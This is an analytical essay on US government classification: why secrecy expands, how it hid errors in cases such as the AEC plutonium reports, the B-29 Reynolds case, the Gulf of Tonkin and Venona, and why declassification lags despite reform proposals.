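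Agencies applied the phrase "intelligence sources and methods" even more broadly. A 1947 law required the director of central intelligence to protect sources and methods but didn't define them, and neither did later presidential orders. Agencies used the phrase to classify material only indirectly linked to a source or method. They sometimes applied it to information from books, newspapers and broadcasts, on the theory that even these could reveal how analysts work. This is one of the clearest cases of secrecy creep in the commission's report, because agencies used the phrase to cover more information without any change in its legal wording.

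Officials can expand secrecy without breaking a rule. Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), an introduction to a 1976 CIA study of classification, argues that the larger problem is the number of documents that technically meet the classification standard but shouldn't be secret.

### Secrets as bargaining assets

Agencies also withhold secrets from each other. Moynihan described the government as a market in which an agency gives up a secret only in exchange for something, such as another agency's secret or access to a meeting. An agency with more secrets has more to trade, so it has a reason to classify more information and to limit who can see it.

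His main example was VENONA, an Army project that decoded Soviet messages about espionage in the United States. The Army began passing the results to the FBI in 1948, but nobody told the CIA until 1952, and President Truman may never have known. An American cipher clerk had told the Soviets about the project in 1948, four years before the CIA learned of it.

VENONA is strong evidence that agencies withhold important secrets from each other, but weaker evidence that they trade them. The decoded messages showed that Soviet agents had deeply penetrated the CIA's wartime predecessor, so the Army and the FBI had good reason to be careful about what they shared with the CIA, whatever their other motives.

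Former intelligence officers gave the *Washington Post* a more direct example. They said the CIA had raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center, which belonged to a rival office, couldn't see it. If they were right about the motive, the CIA was using secrecy against a rival. Goitein and Shapiro cite this account, along with a former Reagan official's guess that protecting turf accounted for as much as 90% of classification. No sample supports that figure, and nobody has shown that bargaining explains more than a small part of classification.

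Secrecy can also make information seem more important. A general once told an expert on secrecy that he read only Top Secret documents. In 1960, a public survey of a thousand Cubans found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. The researchers sent it to American agencies, which backed an invasion the following year in the hope of a popular uprising. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified. He was speculating, but if officials do read secret papers first, anyone who wants them to read a paper has a reason to mark it secret.

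Rivalry may then spread the practice from one agency to another. Moynihan thought that competing organisations come to resemble each other, and complained that half the buildings in Washington contained an intelligence bureau. He presented this as organisation theory and did not claim to have measured its effect on the growth of secrecy.

### Labels beneath classification

Officials can restrict information without classifying it. Agencies surveyed by the Moynihan Commission reported at least 52 different markings for unclassified information, such as "Limited Official Use". Almost any employee could apply one, with little oversight. Some people mistook these markings for a fourth level of classification and treated the documents accordingly.

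Weak labels can also lead officials to formally classify more information. Some admitted to the commission that they had classified information inappropriately because they didn't trust other agencies to protect it otherwise. This is unusually good evidence because they were admitting to breaking the rules.

It is less certain that officials switch to labels when classification becomes harder. They have an incentive to, because a label lets them skip most of the classification procedure. But the commission's questionnaire counted labels at one point in time, so it can't show whether officials moved information from one system to the other. The labels remained in use after the commission ended. In May 2009, Obama asked for recommendations on reforming both classification and these other restrictions, according to a report that year by The Constitution Project, a legal advocacy group.

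### Falls in classification and the case for outside causes

Secrecy doesn't always expand, and some of the best evidence comes from the Moynihan Commission itself. Besides the record low in classification actions in the mid-1990s, it reported that fewer than 5,400 people could make original classification decisions in 1995, down from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s. Intelligence agencies had also cut the number of compartments, which limit secrets to selected people with clearances, from an estimated 800 in the late 1980s to about 300. They had moved most of one important kind of satellite imagery from a compartment down to Secret so that many more soldiers could use it.

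These falls show that secrecy can shrink. They also count against Weber's account, in which officials hoard information and legislators fight to get it. According to *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Moynihan's later book on secrecy, the executive branch started most efforts to reduce secrecy, and Congress opposed many of them. The review credits Hazel O'Leary, Bill Clinton's energy secretary, with a limited but real change in her department's culture of secrecy.

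One can still defend the bureaucratic explanation by saying that officials constantly favour secrecy and strong leaders sometimes overrule them, which may well be true. But if we attribute every increase in secrecy to officials and every decrease to leaders, no evidence could count against the explanation. To be testable, it must predict something that other explanations don't.

The main rival explanation is that secrecy grows because threats grow. The political scientist David Gibbs calls this the External Threat approach and contrasts it with bureaucratic politics and with the view that officials use secrecy to mislead their own people. The threat explanation explains a good deal. VENONA showed that Soviet espionage was real, and classification fell after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Defense Department's inspector general also concluded in 1995 that needless classification did not explain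 the size of the department's secret holdings.

However, ISOO's estimate of classification actions rose from 3.6 million in 1995 to about 6.5 million in fiscal 1997, quiet years when secrecy should have stayed low if threats were the whole explanation. *Secrecy in International and Domestic Policy Making* (Moynihan and Wyden, 2000) claimed that the secret side of government had grown consistently since the end of the Cold War, even as the armed forces shrank. Consistent growth doesn't fit the commission's own figures for the early 1990s. And since the counts are imprecise, even the rise after 1995 is only moderate evidence against the threat explanation.

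Original classification decisions fell again between fiscal 2011 and 2012, dropping sharply to their lowest total since 1996, according to POGO's *Executive Office Reports That Classification Is Declining*. No rival power had just collapsed, so a change in threat is not an obvious explanation. But secrecy may not have really fallen, because officials can classify the same material without making an original decision. In the 1990s, some agencies told the Moynihan Commission that they were making fewer original decisions because they were relying more on classification guides.

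A threat may lead a government to restrict information, and penalties, classification guides and bureaucratic rivalries may then keep the restrictions in place. George Kennan, the diplomat who shaped early American policy towards the Soviet Union, wrote to Moynihan that much of the secrecy system arose from efforts to penetrate Stalin's secretive government. Moynihan cited the letter in his testimony as evidence that the system had survived largely intact after the Soviet Union collapsed.

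Outsiders are badly placed to judge how much secrecy is justified. Berlinski (2016) points out in *D.C. Confidential* that people who could rebut Moynihan by revealing a vital secret will stay silent, so the public hears more about silly secrets than about justified ones. This objection is weaker against the commission than against an outside critic, because its members and staff included people who had seen classified files, and a former CIA director endorsed its conclusions.

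Growth in the total number of records is perhaps the harder rival explanation to rule out. Suppose a government writes 10 million documents and classifies 1 million, and twenty years later writes 100 million and classifies 8 million. The number of classified documents has risen eightfold, but their share has fallen from 10% to 8%. ISOO's counts don't include the total number of documents the government produced, so they can't separate growth in secrecy from growth in paperwork. Officials have also stretched "sources and methods", an old reason for secrecy, to cover new kinds of information, and this is better evidence of secrecy creep than any rise in volume.

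## How secrecy has hidden error and misconduct

Fear, habit and rivalry can produce a lot of needless secrecy even when officials have nothing to hide. Critics also make the more serious charge that officials use secrecy to cover up their own errors and misconduct. They often cite four American cases as evidence, but the cases differ a good deal in what they prove, partly because people use "cover-up" to mean three different things.

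Suppose the engineer's agency was legally required to warn power companies about the flaw in the grid software within 30 days and didn't. If the official who receives the memo marks it Secret so that nobody finds out, the official is deliberately concealing wrongdoing. If the agency broke no law, but the memo quotes its director calling such a flaw impossible, the official might mark it Secret to avoid embarrassing the director. Or the official may have a good reason for secrecy, but the memo recommends a repair that won't work. Engineers at the power companies would notice this honest error at once, but it survives because they can't read the memo.

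It is easier to show that secrecy protected an honest error than that an official used it to conceal wrongdoing or avoid embarrassment, because the error and a list of who couldn't see it are enough, while evidence of motive is hard to get. Punishment might deter an official with a bad motive, but it won't fix a mistake that nobody inside has noticed. An honest error can also lead to deliberate concealment if someone inside discovers it and then hides it.

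### Plutonium and the fear of lawsuits

The best evidence of motive comes from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the American nuclear programme on 1 January 1947. The AEC inherited reports of experiments in which doctors working for the wartime bomb project had injected patients with plutonium. In its 1995 report, the president's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) traced how the AEC came to keep those reports secret.

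In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the bomb project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients. He thought it revealed nothing beyond what the declassification guide already allowed. An AEC declassification officer overruled him in February, writing that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public and that, unless someone had documented the legal side, the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit". Neither reason had anything to do with foreign enemies. The AEC reclassified the report on 31 March.

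In a memo of 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood turned the same reasoning into a general instruction. The AEC was to release no document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents Secret. Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) contrasted the memo with officials' claim to the public, repeated for decades, that they kept such secrets only to protect national security.

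The AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote two letters that year setting conditions for future human experiments. Patients had to have some prospect of benefiting, and had to understand and agree to the treatment. ACHRE explains that the letters also tied the declassification of past experiments to these conditions. This made experiments that broke the AEC's new ethical rules harder to publish than those that met them. All seventeen of the earlier plutonium injections failed both conditions, so the reports on them had to stay secret.

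Staff soon applied the policy to more than experiments. In May 1947 the AEC's declassification chief noted that his section was counting routine checks on plant workers as human experiments, although a colonel thought that only deliberate exposures needed to be secret. In February 1948 Harold Hodge, a University of Rochester pharmacologist, protested that one disputed chapter contained no human experimentation, unless, he said, weighing a man counted. Papers in ACHRE's notes show that public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical reports before release until at least April 1949.

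The AEC refused to release the reports even though the directors of two divisions at Argonne National Laboratory, who knew the science, said that doing so would not harm the national interest. ACHRE thought that some officials may have believed a scandal in 1947 might damage the nuclear weapons programme, and with it the country's security.

It is harder to say whether the AEC was hiding wrongdoing or only avoiding embarrassment. The officer who feared a lawsuit thought the doctors had probably obtained consent, though ACHRE could not tell the basis for that belief. He may have expected an unjustified suit, but the secrecy made it harder for patients and their families to find out whether they had good grounds to sue. In its recommendations, the committee treated such concealment as a distinct wrong. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), it proposed financial compensation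 for people whose participation the government had deliberately tried to hide to avoid liability or embarrassment, as well as for those who had suffered physical harm.

The secrecy may have misled officials too. In 1950 an official named Thompson denied that the government was running such experiments. The Harvard Crimson's *Official Denied Existence of Gov't Radiation* reports that his letter came out at a committee meeting forty years later, where a speaker named Moreno said Thompson was either misinformed or covering up, but nobody could tell which.

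The committee's search brought the Haywood memo to the public in 1994, 47 years after it was written. A fuller 1950 report on plutonium became available in 1971, after the scientist Patricia Durbin pressed for its release. Widespread safety procedures for plutonium workers had relied on its data, which outside scientists couldn't check for 21 years.

ACHRE concluded that since about 1950 officials had very rarely classified the mere existence of radiation research on people. It also accepted that some of the secrecy was justified.

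### The B-29 that caught fire over Georgia

In the AEC case, unusually, officials wrote down their motive for secrecy. People have been arguing for more than twenty years about the motive in the case of an Air Force bomber that crashed near Waycross, Georgia, on 6 October 1948.

A B-29 had taken off to test secret electronic equipment when an engine caught fire. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. Louis Fisher, a specialist in constitutional law at the Library of Congress, reconstructs the lawsuit from court records in *The State Secrets Privilege* (2007). He writes that when the government first refused to hand over the report, in January 1950, it relied on a law about the custody of official papers and on the rules against hearsay, and did not mention military secrets.

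In June, Judge William Kirkpatrick ruled that the widows were entitled to the report. The Air Force raised national security only after this ruling. Its secretary, Thomas Finletter, said the plane had been on a confidential mission, carrying confidential equipment. He objected to disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The Air Force's top lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment.

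Kirkpatrick ordered the government to show the report to him alone so that he could check. When it refused, he awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him, warning that the power the government wanted came close to a privilege for records that were merely embarrassing. But in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3 without reading the report. The majority reasoned that a report on a plane testing secret electronics might well mention the electronics, and that the widows could question the three surviving crew members. The widows settled for $170,000.

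Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash. In February 2000 she searched online for "B-29" and "accident" and found a hobbyist who sold declassified accident reports. She bought the report on her father's crash, which her family had been unable to get for half a century. It mentioned secret equipment a few times but did not describe it. According to Fisher, it showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields to the engines and had not briefed the civilians on parachutes or emergency escape. In 1949 the widows' lawyers had asked whether the government had prescribed any changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating. The government answered no, which Fisher calls a lie.

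The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived them. The Supreme Court rejected their request in 2003. A district court then dismissed a new suit, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2005.

Much of the appeals court's decision depended on the word "its" in Finletter's sentence. The families read the sentence as a claim that the accident report contained secrets about the mission and the electronics, which would have been nearly or wholly false. The judges thought he could just as well have meant the operation and performance of the bomber, which the report did discuss. The widows' lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s. *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005) held that a statement with a reasonable truthful reading could not be perjury, and that without perjury the families had no claim of fraud on the court.

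In its 2006 brief in *Herring v. United States*, the Justice Department also pointed out that the report named the electronics squadron involved and said that its projects needed aircraft able to drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. An enemy might have used such details to learn about Banshee, a project to build a pilotless guided missile. The department denied that the Air Force had invented a secret to win a precedent, noting that its main argument in the 1950s was the much broader claim that department heads could withhold any document in the public interest. The Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal that year.

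The courts did not find that the secrecy was justified. The appeals court asked whether two officials' statements could be read as true, under a standard it deliberately made very hard to meet. It said it did not need to decide whether the report revealed anything sensitive about the mission, and it did not examine the answer about engine modifications. The government's 2006 brief said it knew of no sign that fires in B-29 engines had been a classified subject, yet its best defence was that the report revealed how the B-29 worked. The two positions can be reconciled if the technical details were more sensitive than the fires, but that is a much narrower claim than Finletter's.

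Concealment of wrongdoing is also unproven. The national security claim came suspiciously late, but lawyers often try their broadest argument first. Harmon also argued that airmen would speak less freely to accident investigators if their words could be used in court, and in 1984 the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for such statements. An honest officer could have wanted to protect the report for that reason alone.

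In 1949 a New York judge faced a similar demand for secrecy over a Navy plane crash. He read the report himself, found no military secret in it, and ordered its release. If a judge had done the same with the B-29 report, the argument over a pronoun fifty years later would have been unnecessary.

### An attack that probably didn't happen

The Gulf of Tonkin case seems to have begun with an honest mistake. On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*. Two days later the Navy reported a second attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam and used the report to get Congress to authorise wider military action. Much of the evidence for the second attack came from North Vietnamese messages that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted, and it kept them secret to protect its ability to collect more.

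Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, re-examined those intercepts for an article in the agency's classified journal in early 2001. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, he concluded that the North Vietnamese navy attacked nobody on the night of 4 August and was salvaging boats damaged two days before. He also concluded that the agency had presented its intercepts in a way that kept the Johnson administration from getting the full story. A press account reproduced in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* cited two people familiar with his work as saying that NSA officers had deliberately distorted intelligence to cover up their mistakes.

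If that is right, an honest error in reading messages led to deliberate concealment, perhaps within days. Secrecy made both easier. Sceptics outside the agency had doubted the second attack for years, but they couldn't compare the agency's summaries with the original messages.

In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, credited Hanyok with making an even more convincing case than earlier historians that no attack took place. But he tried to refute some of Hanyok's other statements, which Hanyok (2006) defended in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*. The remaining dispute is mostly about how the agency handled the evidence, and probably about intent, which intercepts alone can't establish.

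Some witnesses still contradict Hanyok on the attack itself. Proceedings (2010), the US Naval Institute's magazine, printed the accounts of two Navy pilots who saw gun flashes on the water near the destroyers. It also cited written statements from men who believed they had seen the lights of small, fast boats. James Stockdale, another pilot in the air that night, insisted there were no boats. NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an earlier Top Secret history, quotes him at the start of its account of the crisis. The intercepts seem better evidence than the witnesses on either side, because frightened men are unreliable observers in the dark.

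The NSA then kept Hanyok's article secret too. The historian Matthew Aid requested it in April 2004. According to History News Network, he told the *New York Times* about the article after learning that senior NSA officials were trying to block its release. The newspaper reported that officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence used to justify the war in Iraq. The agency released the article in late 2005, nearly five years after Hanyok published it internally and 41 years after the events.

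The delay looks like an attempt to avoid embarrassment, though the evidence is second-hand and there may also have been more ordinary causes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) counts nearly 200 related documents that the agency declassified in 2005 and 2006, more than 140 of them Top Secret. Reviewing that many documents takes time, but the agency finished the first batch quickly once the dispute was in the newspapers.

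### Venona and what Truman knew

Venona was an Army project that decoded Soviet messages about espionage. The Army kept it secret to protect a codebreaking success, and nobody claims that it was hiding a crime. Work on the messages continued until 1980. Moynihan complained that the Army and the FBI kept the results from President Truman, who went on dismissing accusations of Soviet espionage that the messages partly supported. If Moynihan was right, secrecy kept the president's honest error from being corrected.

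Moynihan's main document is an FBI memo from October 1949. It describes a disagreement between Rear Admiral Earl Stone, who wanted the president and the CIA to be told about the decoded messages, and General Carter Clarke, who did not. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke and said he would take personal responsibility for telling the president if the contents required it.

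This shows that officers considered telling Truman through normal channels and decided against it, but not that Bradley never told him. In the official 1996 volume on Venona, two government historians had already inferred that Truman either never got a briefing or did not grasp its significance. They based this on his repeated denunciations of the charges against Alger Hiss and Harry Dexter White, who both appear in the messages under cover names. One of the two historians returned to the question in the CIA's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), quoting their earlier admission that no definitive evidence showed he had been told.

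The second possibility, that Truman was told but did not understand, deserves more weight than it usually gets. The Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* notes that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had been sending Truman unsubstantiated claims about communists in the government. If someone passed on a finding from Venona without explaining where it came from, Truman could easily have taken it for another of these claims. Secrecy about the source would then have misled him even though he received the information.

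Other historians think the messages did influence him. John Haynes and Harvey Klehr, who wrote a history of Venona, argued that by early 1947 it had helped persuade the administration to screen federal employees for loyalty and to create the CIA. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* replied that the two historians offered no proof and that Moynihan's evidence pointed the other way. The timing also weakens their case. The Army began passing its results to the FBI in 1948, so any influence on the White House a year earlier would have needed another route, and nobody has documented one.

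Truman probably never got a proper briefing, but this conclusion rests heavily on the absence of records, and officials had every reason not to put the matter in writing. The effect on the public is much better established. Americans argued for more than four decades about who had spied for the Soviet Union, while the government held some of the best evidence. The Soviets probably knew about the project by 1948, or by 1945 according to some accounts. The government began publishing the messages in 1995, when Moynihan's commission was asking for them.

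Publication did not end the argument. Codebreakers had read only a tiny fraction of the intercepted messages, and some cover names remain unidentified, as the historian Athan Theoharis points out in a chapter posted by the Federation of American Scientists. Historians could probably have settled more of the identifications if they had been able to test them in the 1950s, when many of the people involved were alive to answer. But the Army could not have allowed that without confirming which messages it could read.

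### Why the ban on hiding mistakes is hard to enforce

Haywood's instruction would now violate section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526, which bans classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. The ban applies when officials first classify information, keep it classified or fail to declassify it. Had the order been in force in 2005, it would have covered an agency that withheld Hanyok's article to avoid comparisons with Iraq. ClearanceJobs' *Who's Policing Overclassification* (2019) quotes the ban and raises the question of who enforces it.

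Section 1.7 bans classifying information "in order to" hide a crime or a blunder, so officials may still classify a document that reveals one if they have a different purpose. The ban could hardly be broader, because plans for a bungled operation may still contain the name of an informant. The B-29 report contained a few details about a secret project and a lot about neglected engines. An official who wanted only to hide the neglect could have cited the project as the reason for secrecy. So could an official who wanted both to hide the neglect and to protect the project, and section 1.7 has no rule for mixed motives.

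Evidence of a bad purpose is also scarcer than it was in 1947. Officials could then classify information as Confidential because it might damage the government's standing, even if it didn't endanger national security, so they had little reason to disguise that motive. A 1951 presidential order limited classification to national security, and later orders banned classification to hide mistakes. An official who wants to avoid embarrassment now has a strong reason to record a different motive. ACHRE found that concern about public relations outlasted the 1951 order. In the early 1970s, officials reportedly still gave it as a reason for withholding details of the plutonium injections.

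Copying makes a marking's purpose even harder to trace. Suppose the official in 2026 marks the grid memo's paragraph Secret to hide a missed deadline. The evaluator who copies the marking into her report in 2028 has no such motive. By 2035 a hundred people might have copied it, and an inspector who questioned everyone who had applied the marking would find only one with a bad motive.

Enforcement also depends on someone complaining. ISOO accepts complaints about the order from people inside or outside the government, but outsiders rarely know that there is anything to complain about, and insiders who do know may work for the person they would be accusing. ISOO's director can order declassification when an agency has broken the rules, although the agency can appeal to the president and the information stays secret in the meantime. National Security Law Brief, a student-run legal publication,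 is therefore only half right when it argues that ISOO has no direct authority to compel agencies to do anything and needs the power to punish them. The agency has the power to discipline the official, and it may be the same agency that the official broke section 1.7 to protect.

None of this shows that officials often break the rule. Goitein and Shapiro found no one who had lost a job for overclassification, but that is equally consistent with officials rarely hiding mistakes and with officials rarely getting caught. Even perfect enforcement would not correct honest errors. Section 1.7 would not have helped Truman, because nobody in the Army was trying to mislead him.

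### What four cases can't show

All four cases came out partly through luck. A daughter typed two search terms into a computer. A president appointed a committee with the authority to search old files. An agency employed a historian who was willing to criticise it, and an outsider heard about the historian's article. A senator who ran a commission on secrecy took an interest in Soviet spies. These cases prove that secrecy has hidden embarrassing facts and protected errors, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because we only know about the cases that came out.

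The number of known cases depends on two things, the number of real ones and the chance that any one of them surfaces:

known cases = real cases × chance of surfacing

Nobody knows what share of the cases in which secrecy hid error or misconduct become public, so the total can't be estimated from the known cases. Four known cases would suggest about eight in total if half become public, but about 4,000 if only one in a thousand does. More than four cases are known, but a longer list has the same problem.

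ACHRE's work shows that the number of known cases can depend heavily on who is looking. In late 1993, congressional auditors knew of thirteen occasions on which the government had secretly and deliberately released radiation into the environment. The number rose far higher after the defence and energy departments searched their files. The releases had happened decades earlier, so the increase came from the searching. Other searches might not find as much, since the departments were searching in an area where auditors had already found something.

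The known cases are also not a representative sample. The AEC's motive is clear because officials wrote it down and someone kept the document. Concealment arranged by telephone would leave no such record, and officials with the most to hide have the most reason to destroy records, so the known cases would be milder than the hidden ones. But families, journalists and historians look hardest where the harm was greatest, which would make the known cases worse than average. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

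The known cases are also biased against the government, because a declassified Air Force accident report that contains a real secret and no negligence is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit or a book. To estimate how often secrecy hides mistakes, researchers would have to take a random sample of old secret files and examine why officials classified each one. No such study seems to exist, and even that study would miss records that officials destroyed or never made.

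## Why declassification falls behind

In 1997 the Moynihan Commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access* estimated that agencies held over 1.5 billion classified pages at least 25 years old. Agencies planned to review fewer than half of them, about 719 million. A little over a year into a new automatic release programme, they had declassified 57 million.

The estimate was rough because agencies had mostly counted boxes rather than pages. Some boxes were partly empty, and others held shoes, drug samples or, in one case, a mock hand grenade. But even if there were only half as many pages as estimated, clearing them at that pace would have taken about 13 years, and more files would have reached 25 years old in the meantime.

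### What it costs to release a page

An official can classify a page in seconds by picking a marking from a menu, but somebody normally has to read the page before it can be released 25 years later. Bill Clinton tried to avoid this in 1995 with Executive Order 12958, which presumed that records over 25 years old were declassified unless an agency acted to exempt them. He said large-scale release would not depend on having enough people to read every line. Most agencies decided to read every line anyway, partly because their file lists were vague or wrong, and partly because they had always done it that way.

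| Method | Approximate cost per page |
|---|---|
| Line-by-line review, some agencies' estimates in the 1990s | $1 or more |
| All declassification review, fiscal 2013 | $1.65 |
| Sampling by the National Archives, 1992 | 7 cents |
| Mass release from the National Archives, 1994 | Less than 0.04 cents |

The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Setting Priorities* (2014) reports that agencies spent almost $100 million reviewing 60 million pages. The 2013 figure is the first total divided by the second, and the other figures are the commission's. After inflation, agencies in 2013 paid around fourteen times as much per page as sampling cost in 1992.

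In the cheaper methods, archivists survey a group of records, set aside the sensitive files, and release the rest unread. Agencies avoid these methods because they sometimes release a real secret, and a reviewer has far more to fear from that than from withholding too much. Many agencies instead had two or more people read each page.

To save time, reviewers doing the automatic 25-year review only pass or fail a record. They don't black anything out, so one sensitive word keeps the whole record secret. In fiscal 2013 they passed 49% of pages. From 2009 to 2013 they failed about 115 million pages, which other reviewers will have to review again from scratch when the records are 50 years old, or earlier if somebody asks for them. A page therefore needs about one and a half reviews on average, not counting reviews by other agencies.

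The board wanted reviewers to redact the sensitive words and release the rest. It pointed out that they already do this for documents people specifically request, and released 97% of those pages in whole or in part in 2013. But they released 84% in full, so redaction explains only a small part of the higher release rate. In another kind of review that allowed redaction, reviewers released only 16% of pages. Requesters probably choose more releasable documents, and reviewers may try harder when someone is waiting for an answer.

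Automatic release also has large exceptions. In 1997 agencies were planning to exempt more than three quarters of a billion pages. The FBI got a waiver from the 25-year rule by promising to review its other old files quickly, but it had released none of them under that deal by the time of the commission's report. Nuclear weapons secrets fall under the Atomic Energy Act, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

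### One report and three agencies

The evaluator's 2028 report quotes the engineer's Secret paragraph about the grid software. Suppose the report also includes a sentence from an intelligence agency about foreign hackers. Three agencies now have an equity (an official interest) in the report, so each must agree before the public can read it.

The report carries a declassification date, but the commission found that officials rarely acted on such dates when they passed. Suppose nobody looks at the report until the automatic deadline of 31 December 2053 approaches. Under the procedure that the board charted in 2014, which may well change by then, it would go through these steps:

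1. Reviewers at the evaluator's agency read the report for their own secrets. If they find one, the report fails and waits until 2078. If they don't, they list the other two agencies on a form and send the report, still classified, to the National Archives.
2. Staff at the National Declassification Center, a unit of the Archives, check the quality of that review. The Energy Department samples the batch for nuclear secrets. If it finds any, the originating agency must go through the whole batch page by page.
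3. The centre notifies the engineer's agency, which passes or fails the report, and then the intelligence agency, which does the same. Either can name a fourth agency that the form left out.
4. If everyone passes the report, archivists check it for private information and put it on the open shelves. If anyone fails it, they withdraw the whole report, including the pages that nobody objects to.

The current order allows up to three extra years for these referrals, so the report might not come out until the end of 2056. Each additional agency also makes release less likely. If each of three agencies independently passed 80% of the reports it saw, the share that all of them passed would be

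0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

If five agencies each had to approve a report's release, and each independently approved 80% of reports, only 33% would be released. The 80% is invented, and the agencies' decisions are probably not independent, since a harmless report is harmless to all of them. The real share would then be higher than 33%, but still below the share that any one agency approves.

In the 1990s, referrals made up as much as a third of the State Department's declassification work, and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that 90% of its product needed referral. Staff had to copy each referred record, package it securely and sometimes send it by courier. The other agency had no deadline for replying, and if it had closed, there was often nobody to ask, so the record stayed secret.

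One remedy is for agencies to share their declassification guides, so that a single reviewer can recognise what each agency still needs to keep secret. The Public Interest Declassification Board reported in 2012 that agencies rarely did so, because they feared losing control of their information. It proposed that an agency unwilling to share its guide should lose the right to review its information in other agencies' files.

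Electronic records make this harder. The board described one intelligence agency accumulating a petabyte of classified data every 18 months, equivalent to 20 million filing cabinets of text. One person can review about ten cabinets a year, so the board calculated that the agency would need two million reviewers. That assumes a petabyte every year. At one every 18 months, the agency would need about 1.3 million, which is also impossible.

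Old electronic files can also become unreadable before anyone reviews them. The commission had already found government data on punch cards that no surviving machine could read.

### How a secrecy law became an advisory board

The commission's main proposal was a law that would limit classification to ten years unless the agency recertified the information after assessing the current risk. After 30 years, all information would be released unless its release would demonstrably harm a person or an ongoing government activity. Officials would also have to weigh the public benefit of disclosure, and a national declassification centre, preferably at the National Archives, would coordinate the work.

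The commission wanted a law partly because a new president can replace a predecessor's order. Under Jimmy Carter, officials had written declassification dates on documents. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order invalidated those dates and let officials write "Originating Agency's Determination Required" instead of a date. By 1992 they were putting that phrase on 95% of newly classified documents.

Moynihan and three other members of the commission introduced a bill in May 1997, and the Senate leaders of both parties sponsored it. A Senate committee approved an amended version without opposition in 1998. According to *Senate Committee Adopts Substitute Bill for Moynihan's Government Secrecy Reform Act* (1998), the amendments replaced the declassification centre with an oversight office in the Executive Office of the President.

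The bill then stalled, as Moynihan told the Senate in *Government Secrecy Reform Act* (1998). In September Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, had written that the administration couldn't accept a requirement to weigh public benefit, because it could encourage judges to intrude on the president's authority over secrets. Three anti-secrecy groups replied that no court would ever release national security information over a president's objection. They thought the possibility of review still made agencies behave better, and noted that the CIA had released its total intelligence budget in 1997 only when it had to defend keeping it secret in court.

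Berger also called the ten-year limit unworkable. Officials were setting more than half of their original classification decisions to last longer than that, and he predicted that agencies would need hundreds of people to write the certifications. His prediction was realistic. Half of the original decisions in fiscal 1997 is about 80,000, and if each certification took half a day, writing them would keep about 180 people busy all year. But a few hundred salaries would have added little to the billions the government already spent on classification each year.

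Representative Lee Hamilton, who helped write the bill, refused to drop the provision for weighing public benefit and declared reform dead in that Congress. Moynihan introduced the bill again (*The Government Secrecy Reform Act*), but by July 2000 he was asking for much less. Government Executive's *Senate bill calls for advisory board on declassification* (2000) describes the new bill, and Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board that year. The board can recommend that the president release a record but can't order its release.

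The board's *Recommendations and Reports* lists its first major report, from 2008, which identified 15 problems with declassification and proposed remedies. In 2009 the board gathered public comments on possible reforms, including a national declassification centre, which the commission had asked for twelve years earlier. Barack Obama created the centre at the National Archives as part of that year's overhaul.

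The board made 14 recommendations in 2012 and six more in 2014. In 2020 it called for a uniform, integrated and modernised system, and in 2023 it wrote to the president about reforming the executive order. In its report on 2025, the board again asks for structural reform. The table shows what happened to the main proposals, based on the text of the 2009 order, which still seems to be in force.

| Proposal | Source | Result |
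|---|---|---|
| Put the rules of classification in a statute | Commission, 1997 | Dropped after the bill failed |
| Ten-year limit unless the agency recertifies | Commission, 1997 | Dropped. Ten years is only a default, and officials can choose up to 25 |
| Release at 30 years unless harm is demonstrable | Commission, 1997 | Never enacted. The order sets 25 years, with exemptions |
| National declassification centre | Commission, 1997 | Adopted in 2009 |
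| Two levels of classification instead of three | Board, 2012 | Not adopted |
| End the three extra years for equities | Board, 2012 | Not adopted |
| Review the most wanted topics first, not the oldest files | Board, 2014 | The order still goes by age |
| Software to help reviewers | Board, 2012, repeated in 2014 and 2025 | Agencies are running pilots |

The centre, the one large proposal that a president adopted, did help. It took over a backlog of about 400 million pages, and by late 2014 agencies working under its direction had processed 357 million. But the board put the declassification rate of the centre's procedure at 60%, which would leave about 143 million of the processed pages secret.

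Better software may eventually cut the cost of review. In 2025 the CIA showed the Public Interest Declassification Board several tools that speed up parts of its declassification work, and a university laboratory was testing AI models on real data. The board didn't report how often any of these tools misses a secret or withholds a harmless page. Agencies will need both figures before they can trust the tools with more than sorting.

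The board's report on 2025 also shows that declassification can stall for reasons other than the volume of paper. The board has repeatedly pressed for the release of a summary of what presidential briefings said about al-Qaeda in the three years before the September 11 attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks wrote the summary and wanted it published. It is 7,000 words long, and at $1.65 a page the government could review it for less than $100.

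### The Energy Department's openness drive

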